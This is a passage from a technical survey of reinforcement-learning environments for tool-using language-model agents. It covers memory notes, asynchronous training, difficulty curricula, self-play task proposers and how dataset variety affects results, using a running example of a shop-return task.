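It is also unclear how well SERO would work on tasks with 100 calls. In the ALFWorld results, a task counts as "long" if the planner needs seven or more actions, and SERO made almost no difference on these tasks in familiar settings (90.0% against 90.1%). The weights also shrink quickly. At one checkpoint, 85% of the later oracle steps that Rong and colleagues examined had a weight below 0.05. SERO also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most live services. Its oracle must be able to continue from wherever the agent has ended up, so SynthAPI's reference solutions would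 not be enough, because they are written to run from the start.

### Hints from the environment

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, help the agent before it fails. Their aim is to avoid groups in which every attempt scores 0. Instead of fine-tuning the model on recordings first, they make the environment's replies more helpful during training, in two ways:

- Action guidance suggests what to do next. In the shop, a reply could add that the red mug is in order 1042.
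- Observation enrichment reveals more of the state. `create_return` could list every item's new status as well as the return number.

Trials in ScienceWorld suggested that hints work best early and richer observations work best late. This makes sense because a beginner needs to succeed sometimes, while extra information helps only an agent that can use it. In the main experiments, the environment therefore gave hints near the start of each attempt for the first 100 training steps, then richer observations later in each attempt for the next 100. It added this help only half the time, and every test used the ordinary environment.

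Yuan and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Training with help raised the average score for all six combinations of model and algorithm, by 2.8 percentage points overall, compared with training in the ordinary environment. With GRPO, the smaller model's ScienceWorld score rose from 3.9% to 28.9% after ordinary training and to 34.4% after training with help, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Each reported score is the best from evaluations run every five steps, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

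Hints can make an agent too willing to act. On BFCL tasks where the request lacks a necessary detail, one version of the smaller model scored 41% after ordinary training and 34% after training with hints. The larger model sometimes improved on these tasks. Yuan and colleagues also found that feedback should be consistent within a group of attempts. If one attempt gets a hint and another doesn't, the difference in their scores is partly due to the hint.

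### When the record outgrows the context window

When a long attempt fills the context window, the harness can drop part of the text, summarize it or let the agent keep notes outside the window. Each option can lose important information. If the text about return R1 disappears before the refund, the shop's agent may register a second return. If Dana's first message disappears, the agent may forget that she is keeping the blue mug.

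Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, train agents to keep notes in ordinary files. Their Coding Agent Memory Gym has four environments: shopping over six sessions, software repair, research in a collection of documents, and machine-learning model development. In each, the agent has a shell and a folder that lasts for the whole attempt. Before the harness replaces the context, the agent must save a short file describing its progress, and it can keep any other files. For Dana's task, a useful note would be "return red mug only; R1 registered; gift-card refund still to do".

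Nothing in the reward mentions memory. If a note helps the agent succeed 50 turns later, the task's reward has to reinforce the writing of that note, which is a hard case of the credit problem. Luo, Mao and colleagues use PPO with a separate advantage for each response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,800 attempts and compared it with other ways of managing memory:

| Method | Average success on 512 test tasks |
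|---|---|
| Untrained model with files | 17.4% |
| Trained to use special memory tools | 25.3% |
| Trained to summarize its context | 48.0% |
| Trained to use files | 54.4% |

Both methods solved about 97% of the shopping tasks, so the advantage over summaries came from the other three environments. The model with special memory tools used them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo, Mao and colleagues suggest that file commands are easier to learn because the model has seen many of them in its earlier training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already gave file commands a higher probability than calls to the special tools.

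Two tests indicate that the notes caused part of the success. When the researchers blanked an agent's files at the first change of context, average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. When they excluded the responses that handled memory from the policy update, the trained model reached only 21.1%, close to its starting level.

### When the agent sees a different view

A harness that shortens the context also changes what the agent sees, and agents can become dependent on one format. Nie and colleagues studied this dependence with workflows of four, eight and sixteen actions, in which an agent transforms tables with tools. At every step, the prompt shows the current tables and two possible actions, so the agent needs no memory. It has to pick the right action and write the call. The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

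A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned the four-action workflows perfectly but did not carry the skill over to longer ones:

| Training | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Four-action workflows | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Workflows of the tested length | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Longer workflows were harder both because they required more actions and because tables from earlier steps accumulated in the prompt. Nie and colleagues made a compact view that still names every table but shows only the contents needed for the next correct action. With this view, the model trained on four actions completed 18 of 20 sixteen-action workflows, compared with none without it.

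Training on the compact view caused the reverse problem. In three training runs on sixteen-action workflows, the model completed all 50 test workflows in the compact view and none in the full view. Models trained on the full view completed 35 to 49 in that view and 24 to 50 in the compact one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the compact view also failed every test in the full view, while one trained on the full view succeeded in both. Mixing the two views in training did not help much. In a small trial, a model trained this way completed all ten workflows in the compact view but only one of ten in the full view.

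The compact view partly reveals the right action, because it shows exactly the tables that action needs. To test whether this hint explained the failure, Nie and colleagues also trained models with a view that always shows the two newest tables, whatever the right action is. Those models completed 38 to 44 of 50 workflows in that view but only 2 of 50 in the full view, so the hint cannot explain the whole failure. In ScienceWorld, however, training on compact observations improved the choice of actions in both views. The effect depends on the task and on how the harness shortens the text. A developer who trains an agent with one method of shortening the context and plans to deploy it with another should test the combination first.

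### Environments that do not wait

Most training environments don't change while the agent thinks. A simulated shop's database, for example, stays the same whether the model takes one second or ten minutes to write its next tool call. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a platform where the simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, so scheduled events may occur before it responds.

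An event can occur at a fixed time or depend on other events. For example, a reply can arrive one minute after the agent sends a message. The agent learns of some events through notifications, which the harness adds to the context before the next step. At the lowest notification setting, only user messages trigger notifications, and the agent has to check for everything else. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. The simulation then skips ahead, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes.

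Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used ARE to build a benchmark in a simulated smartphone. One task is to ask some colleagues who will order a cab, and to order one if nobody answers within three minutes. To find out how much the models' own slowness mattered, Froger and colleagues ran the timed tasks again with a clock that did not count the time spent generating text:

| Model | Clock runs while the model writes | Writing takes no simulated time |
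|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more capable. The comparison still shows that an environment that waits for the agent can hide a serious weakness. When the environment didn't wait, GPT-5 did better with less reasoning, scoring 5.2% at minimal effort, although more reasoning improved its results on most other kinds of task.

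A running clock also makes the score depend on the computers that run the model. The same decisions could meet a deadline on a fast server and miss it on a busy one. In training, this would produce false failures like those timeouts cause. Froger and colleagues reduce this risk by pausing the simulation while the model responds, then moving the clock forward by a matching amount, so that outages and usage limits do not count against the agent.

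### Slow attempts and stale data

A long attempt can also leave processors idle in synchronous training, because each update waits for a full batch of attempts. Suppose eight attempts run on separate processors, with seven taking two minutes and one taking twenty. The processors are then busy for 34 of the 160 available processor-minutes, or 21%.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running attempts and updates at the same time. However, the data become stale because the model changes before the system learns from an attempt. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates staleness that builds up during an attempt from staleness that builds up while the finished attempt waits in a queue. If an attempt begins under version 90 of the model, ends under version 96 and enters an update at version 100, six versions passed during the attempt and four in the queue. A strict limit on this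 lag keeps the data fresh but makes parts of the system wait again.

Long attempts may still be running when training updates the model's weights. Some systems interrupt them and continue with the new weights, so one trajectory mixes several versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) instead keeps several versions running and finishes each attempt with the version that started it.

Stale data can mislead the update, because the scores reflect what an older model did. A common correction compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the model wrote it:

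ratio = π_current / π_old

If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the ratio of new to old is 0.1, and the old attempt is weak evidence of how the current model behaves. Hou and colleagues leave a token out of the update if its ratio is outside a fixed range, which was 0.2 to 4 in their coding experiments.

They also drop GRPO's groups, making one attempt per task and using a value network instead of a group average. A group cannot enter an update until its slowest attempt has finished, and by then the faster ones are stale. In their mathematics experiments with a Python tool, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while their method stayed stable for around a thousand. On SWE-bench Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 23.0% to 27.0% with GRPO and the new range limit on stale tokens, and to 29.8% with single attempts as well. The limit was therefore enough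 to prevent the collapse, and removing the groups added a smaller gain. GLM-5.2's developers used the full method to train that model.

*COPC* (2026) corrects the advantages as well as the weight of each stale token. In its experiments on search tasks, most other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, but COPC remained stable even when the data were 64 updates old. It ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

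## Matching difficulty to the learner

The group-relative update compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the model always passes or always fails a task, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from those attempts, but the developer still pays for them.

If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure is

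1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts includes at least one success about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73). With only eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15%.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
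| 90% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

The balance of successes and failures also matters. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it. When each attempt scores 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 70% and only 0.02 at 2%.

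### Working rules from the industry

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI in early 2026 wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested a mix in which the model passes some tasks 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%. The 0% tasks are included because some become learnable as training goes on. This is more likely if the tasks share skills, which another researcher recommended. In the shop, a model that never finds the red mug among nine orders may start to find it after practising with two orders.

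Developers might discard a task once its pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones. At that rate, groups of attempts would still include both successes and failures, and the variance in outcomes is close to its maximum. Developers probably drop the task because the model can learn more from the same amount of computation on other tasks.

### Hard or impossible

A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard for the model at present, or that nobody can pass it because a tool is broken or the verifier rejects correct work. Running more attempts can turn up a success, which proves the task is possible, but no number of failures proves that it is impossible. For example, a model with a true pass rate of 4.5% would fail all of 64 attempts about one time in twenty.

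One founder told Barber and Denain that a task the model solves 0% of the time is acceptable if another person has solved it without seeing the solution. For the mug task, that person would get Dana's message and the four tools, but not the database. If they return the right mug and the verifier accepts the result, the task is possible and the model has something to learn. If the verifier rejects it, the verifier is faulty. This is a stronger check than running a reference solution whose author has read the whole database.

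The pattern of failures can also suggest that a task is impossible. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to alter existing tasks to suit a particular agent. The model's instructions list two signs that an alteration has made a task impossible: most attempts run out of time, or none succeeds and the failures point to a restriction on the agent's actions. The model must then loosen the restriction instead of adding more. It also receives the agent's results on the unaltered task, so it can determine whether the alteration caused the failures.

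### Generators with a difficulty setting

The simplest way to keep up with a learner is to build a generator with adjustable difficulty. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 of these by hand, mostly for puzzles, algorithms and mathematics. Each has a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. The levels rise separately in each environment:

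1. Training starts with level 0 only.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range.
3. After enough attempts at the highest level, the program checks how many were correct. If at least 90% were, it adds the next level.
4. When the range exceeds a fixed width, the program drops the lowest level.

In the shop, the level could be the number of orders in Dana's account. If the width were four, an agent that had mastered accounts with six orders would next practise on accounts with four to seven orders.

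Zeng, Ivison and colleagues compared this moving range with fixed difficulty ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists and multiply numbers. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, the share of problems that produced mixed scores eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. With fixed ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, some problems remained useful, but far fewer than with the moving range. The moving range did about as well as the range of 0 to 20 or better, even though the test problems came from levels 0 to 19, which should have favoured the fixed range.

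Choosing a good fixed range by hand becomes impractical with many environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but gave worse results for all four models tested.

In the main RLVE result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data gained 3.37 percentage points across six reasoning benchmarks after training with RLVE. Continued training on the original data gained 0.49 points with more than three times the computation. But RLVE introduced new problems as well as adjusting their difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of adjusting difficulty alone.

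Someone also has to decide what makes a problem harder. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues tried having leading language models build the environments, but found it difficult to get unambiguous instructions, varied problems and reliable verifiers without human help. Each of their problems takes a single response, without tools. A request like Dana's can become harder in many ways, such as vaguer wording or stricter shop rules, and these are hard to place on one scale.

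### A model that sets tasks for another

A second model can take over the job of finding problems at the right level. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Neither receives any questions or answers from people. Each round has three steps:

1. The Challenger practises writing questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger earns the most when half the answers agree with the label.
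2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and a program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

If a share p̂ of the answers agree, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

The Challenger's reward for a question is 1 when five of ten answers match, 0.4 when eight match and 0 when all ten match. A penalty for similar questions keeps the Challenger from repeating itself.

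The Challenger did learn to write harder questions. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, with GPT-4o's answers as the standard. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose at first and then fell:

| Solver | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
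| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The reward makes this likely because it measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose a Challenger in the shop wrote "return my mug" for a customer who had bought two. A Solver that guessed would choose each mug about half the time, so this ambiguous task would receive close to the maximum reward.

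Search agents can check their questions against an external source. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that require one or more searches, and a solver learns to answer them with a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write questions with more steps.

### Environments rebuilt around weaknesses

A low score does not explain why the agent failed. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, use failed attempts to decide what the next tasks should practise. Their system has 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, and databases that an agent compiled from the web. After an initial period of training, it repeats four steps:

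1. It selects five environments from each of 20 categories, writes new tasks for them and tests the agent.
2. A diagnostic agent reads the tool calls and verifier feedback from the failures. It lists the weakest environments and describes what the agent needs to practise in each.
3. The generator expands those environments' databases and writes tasks that follow the descriptions.
4. Reinforcement learning continues on the new tasks.

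If the shop's agent kept sending refunds to the original credit card, the next round might contain many requests for gift cards. The generator keeps a task only if a checking agent solves it at least twice in five tries. This removes most impossible tasks, but also many hard ones. A task that the checking agent solves 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of being kept.

Dong, Lu and colleagues ran two rounds with their own 14-billion-parameter model and with a model trained on EnvScaler's applications:

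| Model and benchmark | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B, τ²-bench | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| Agent-World-14B, BFCL | 52.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| Agent-World-14B, MCP-Mark database tasks | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% |
| EnvScaler-8B, τ²-bench | 37.9% | 40.2% | 41.6% |
| EnvScaler-8B, BFCL | 47.6% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| EnvScaler-8B, MCP-Mark database tasks | 9.5% | 13.9% | 15.1% |

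All six scores rose in both rounds, but by less in the second. The comparison does not include a model that received the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

Agent-World's generator has to write new tasks and verifiers, any of which may contain errors. EnvHarness keeps an existing environment's code and verifier and adds a layer around it. (This layer is separate from the harness around the model.) The layer can make three kinds of change:

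- A Stage performs some actions before the agent starts. In the shop, it could register the return in advance, so that only the refund remains.
- A Contract changes which actions the agent can take or what it sees. It could block `create_return` until the agent has called `get_order`.
- A Chain joins two tasks, so that the agent has to complete both Dana's request and another customer's.

To choose a change, a language model studies the agent's successes and failures on the original task. The model tries to make the task easier if the agent usually fails, or to expose a weakness if the agent always succeeds. It then writes a Stage, a Contract or both, and the agent tries the altered task. The model accepts, revises or rejects the change based on the results. This automatic process does not include Chains.

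Huang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on either the original or the altered environments:

| Test | Trained on original environments | Trained on altered environments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar types of task | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| ALFWorld, types of task held out of training | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| WebShop, success rate | 66.0% | 67.4% |

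The altered environments gave better results on three of the four measures, but results on the fourth, ALFWorld's held-out task types, were 0.8 points lower. That difference is too small to show that the changes did harm. However, the 6.5-point gain on familiar tasks did not carry over to unfamiliar ones, where a gain would have been the best evidence of a general skill.

Another experiment gave the opposite result. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agent instead received written advice drawn from earlier attempts. It completed 70.4% of ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks with advice from altered environments, and 61.4% with advice from the original ones.

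*SEAL* (2026) also diagnoses failures and changes the interface in response after every 256 attempts. It removes all the changes for the final test, so the agent cannot depend on them.

### Can agent and environment improve each other without limit?

In these systems, tasks get harder as the agent improves, and training on them improves the agent further. For this to continue indefinitely, the proposer must keep finding tasks just beyond the agent's ability, and the verifier must keep scoring the agent's attempts correctly. The agent must also be able to learn from these tasks, and what it learns must be useful outside the training loop.

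A model can set itself tasks that it does not already know how to solve, because posing a problem is often easier than solving it. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues point out, for example, that a program can differentiate a function and ask a model to integrate the result. The program already has the answer, which is the original function, so it does not need to be able to integrate.

The more serious objection is that the proposer may drift towards tasks that earn it rewards but teach the agent little. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems. Its proposer tended to write trivial ones, such as a function that returns its input. They argue that self-play loops stall when they produce more data without giving the model more to learn. They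 propose improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and bringing in outside information.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, try to prevent drift by changing the proposer's reward. One model writes whole environments as programs, each with a hint, and also learns to act in them. As a designer, it earns the difference between the agent's average scores with and without the hint:

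r = score with hint − score without hint

If the agent scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the designer's reward is 0.5. An impossible or trivial environment earns no reward, as with the maze designer in PAIRED. The designer also draws on documents from a large text collection, so it has material beyond its own output. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored on average 5.3 points higher than the best method with fixed environments across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning.

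However, the hint does not guarantee correct scoring. If a designer misread the shop's rules and wrote the same mistake into both the hint and the verifier, the hint would raise the agent's score and the designer would earn a reward for a faulty task. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead shows the proposer a few examples written by people and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated tasks of medium difficulty.

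Results from J-Zero suggest that a fixed judge is one cause of plateaus. J-Zero trains a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge that scores the answers. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a problem should also be better than one written in a single pass.

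With a 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, while R-Zero peaked in the second round of their tests. When they froze the Judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

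Training the Judge made more difference on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. But the Judge's training data contained many errors. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside evaluator, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round comparisons, rising to 70–80% later. It agreed that the Solver's answer was better than the Challenger's 88% of the time at first, but only about 66% as the questions got harder. The Judge also began as an existing reward model, so the loop started with some outside knowledge.

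Ten rounds without a plateau show that two or three rounds is not a fixed limit, but they are weak evidence about what would happen over a hundred rounds. The ten rounds amounted to 150 training steps for the Solver, and Chu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The tasks also called for written answers rather than long work with tools. For long tasks with tools, the closest evidence is Agent-World, where gains shrank over two rounds.

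An agent could keep improving inside a training loop after the gains stop being useful outside it. RLVE can make its lists longer indefinitely, and a generator could give Dana ten thousand orders. An agent could learn to search them all and still misunderstand which mug she wanted to return.

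## Experience as training data: what the loop yields and which variety helps

An attempt at Dana's task leaves a record of the agent's calls, the shop's replies and the final score. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. In a training environment, experience means scored trajectories, including failed ones.

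Sometimes the agent in these trajectories is a stronger model, and the model in training learns to imitate its successful attempts. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) combines imitation with learning from the student model's own attempts. The student proposes each part of an attempt, and a teacher model accepts or corrects it.

Imitation is often more practical than reinforcement learning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that imitation needs only one good trajectory per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. A founder added that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build.

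A successful trajectory can still be a bad example because, according to Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Trajectory2Gym*, it may contain actions that nothing visible to the agent justifies. The reference solution for the mug task, for example, returns item 1042-1 without looking it up. A model trained to copy this solution would learn to write item numbers it has no way of knowing. Hu and colleagues therefore want the visible history to support every action the model imitates. They also want the data to include enough cases where one call depends on the result of another, as `issue_refund` depends on the return number.

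Some methods train agents on interaction without a score. Liu and colleagues describe one called Early Experience, in which an agent tries alternatives to an expert's actions and learns from what happens next. In the shop, the agent might request a return with the wrong item number and learn what error follows.

### Environments as producers of data

Huang and colleagues call environments "indispensable producers of experiential data". The argument for this view has four steps:

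1. Human records are limited.
2. Interaction exposes the learner's own errors, which recordings do not.
3. Developers can multiply environments.
4. The supply of good environments therefore sets the pace of progress.

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that developers had used up most of the high-quality data that can improve a strong agent, or soon would. Human records also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. For tool use, the shortage is more basic because internet text contains few examples of multi-step work with tools, as Szot and colleagues note.

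Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is close to an ideal case because the checker can judge a proof correctly even if no one has seen anything like it.

Silver and Sutton's essay gives weaker support to mass-produced simulations. They expect agents to learn over months or years from real consequences, such as a user's exam results or resting heart rate. They write that earlier agents mastered simulators with precisely defined rewards but could not move on to open-ended problems. A simulated shop with a fixed verifier is much like those simulators. They also warn that an improving agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data.

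The second step is Li and colleagues' argument that small early mistakes accumulate in training on fixed data because nothing corrects them. If this matters in practice, a model should learn more from its own attempts than from correct solutions written by someone else.

### LOOP: learning from 72 tasks

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, compared these options in AppWorld. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on only 72 tasks from 24 templates. Their method, LOOP (leave-one-out proximal policy optimization), works like this:

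1. The model makes six attempts at each task. The reward is the fraction of AppWorld's tests that an attempt passes.
2. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other five.
3. The program shuffles the attempts and uses them for several updates, with clipping like GRPO's.

LOOP needs no value network and keeps only one copy of the language model in memory. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters when rewards are fractions. For example, one attempt in a group of four might forget the refund and earn 0.75, while the other three do nothing and earn 0.5 each. GRPO reinforces the first attempt as strongly as it would a full success among three complete failures. LOOP gives the first attempt an advantage of 0.25 and the full success an advantage of 1.

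AppWorld has two sets of test tasks, and the harder one includes applications that do not appear in training:

| Method | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating AppWorld's reference solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Imitating the untrained model's own successes | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Imitating the current model's successes, in repeated rounds | 58.3% | 32.8% |
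| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP, dividing by the standard deviation | 61.9% | 39.8% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI o1, without extra training | 61.9% | 36.7% |

The results support the second step of the argument. The model learned more from its own successes than from the reference solutions, and it learned most when those successes came from its current version. Imitating the reference solutions made it far worse, plausibly because they seldom show how an agent finds the information it needs. However, each score comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so the table does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

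Chen and colleagues also compared the model's behaviour before and after training:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that submit several blocks of code at once | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Frequency of giving up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Documentation lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Uses of "assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.02 |
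| Uses of "dummy" (for made-up passwords and the like) per attempt | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The transcripts suggest that the last two rows reflect more than a change of vocabulary. In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. Before training, it assumed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people. Afterwards, it looked them up in the phone's contacts. In the shop, the same habit would lead an agent to open Dana's order before writing an item number.

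Surprisingly, the model did not simply memorize 72 tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its attempts. In 100 attempts at one task after training, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls and four broad strategies. These results fit their explanation, but they did not test it by training with less variety.

A model that starts out weak learns less well from its own attempts. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* found that reinforcement learning alone was unstable for two models with under 2 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning them on demonstrations first made it more stable and more effective. Xu and colleagues, who built EnvFactory, got their largest relative gains from fine-tuning on generated trajectories, and then further gains from reinforcement learning.

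### SynthAPI's scaling study

The third step, multiplying environments, is already under way in EnvScaler and Agent World Model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, concludes that each doubling of the number of environments brings steady gains, but that these soon level off if the environments are not diverse. Huang and colleagues add that even new kinds of environment bring diminishing returns.

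Szot and colleagues measured which kinds of variety help. Their generator, SynthAPI, has four controls:

| Control | What it sets | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | number of applications | a bank or a music service alongside the shop |
| T | instructions per application | "cancel my order" alongside Dana's request |
| S | starting databases per instruction | Dana's request with one order, then with nine |
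| D | batches of data in each database, including the essential one | Dana's older orders and other irrelevant records |

The number of tasks is N = A · T · S. Extra batches make the tasks harder without adding to their number.

Szot and colleagues had GLM-5.2 attempt the tasks and kept one successful trajectory for each of 458,752 tasks. They then trained 849 Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, to imitate different selections of these trajectories. They combined each model's results on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI applications into one score. A model scores 0 if training has not improved it, and 1 if it matches the best result of any trained model on both tests.

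The best number of applications depended on the number of tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, spreading the tasks over eight applications worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 applications were clearly better with 4,096 or more. The eight applications still had unused tools, since even with 1,024 instructions per application, the tasks used only about half the tools in a typical one.

Databases followed the same pattern. One database per instruction worked best with up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. Adding more distractors also helped considerably when the dataset was large.

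### A formula for the mix

Szot and colleagues combined these effects in a formula for the expected score, fitted separately for each size of model:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A · log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T · log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of applications and data. The second is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, and it rises with the number of instructions per application.

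For the 9-billion-parameter model, the constants are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. They give these predictions for two datasets of 32,768 tasks each:

| Dataset | A | T | S | D | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More instructions | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| More variety | 64 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

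With 128 instructions per application, the model already reaches 93% of its performance ceiling, so adding more instructions can help only a little, whereas more variety raises the ceiling.

To test the formula, Szot and colleagues set aside the quarter of training runs that used the most computation and fitted its constants to the rest. They used the formula to predict the scores of the held-out runs, some of which used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. Its predictions were off by 0.0285 on average, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

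The formula predicts scores better than it explains them. Its constants differ greatly between model sizes, with ν ranging from 0.05 to 20. For simplicity, it also treats doubling the number of applications, databases or data batches as equally useful.

Szot and colleagues trained models on both of the datasets in the table. The first number in each cell is the success rate with more instructions, and the second is the rate with more variety:

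| Test | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 38.4% → 45.0% | 53.0% → 56.2% | 73.8% → 74.1% |
| ASTRA-Bench (personal-assistant tasks) | 71.1% → 72.3% | 74.2% → 75.5% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 44.9% → 48.8% | 47.5% → 49.9% | 59.6% → 61.5% |
| New SynthAPI applications | 51.3% → 56.0% | 56.0% → 63.0% | 64.0% → 68.0% |

Variety helped in all twelve comparisons, by 3.2 percentage points on average. The gains on BFCL and ASTRA-Bench are more convincing, because Szot and colleagues did not use those tests to develop the formula. However, the two datasets differ in all four controls, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most. On ASTRA-Bench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% before any training, and training on either dataset lowered that score slightly.

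Training on a large dataset can also make a model worse. Szot and colleagues trained two models on Nemotron-Agentic, NVIDIA's collection of about 335,000 trajectories with simulated tools. In five of eight comparisons, the models did worse than before training. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's short, simple tasks.

Producing the varied dataset in the table would take twice as many applications and twice as many batches of data as the other, but only 8,192 instructions and verifiers instead of 32,768, because each instruction comes with four databases. Needing fewer verifiers could be an advantage if they are the part most likely to contain mistakes. The verifier for Dana's request finds the mugs by name, so it would work with any of the four databases.

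### How far the results extend

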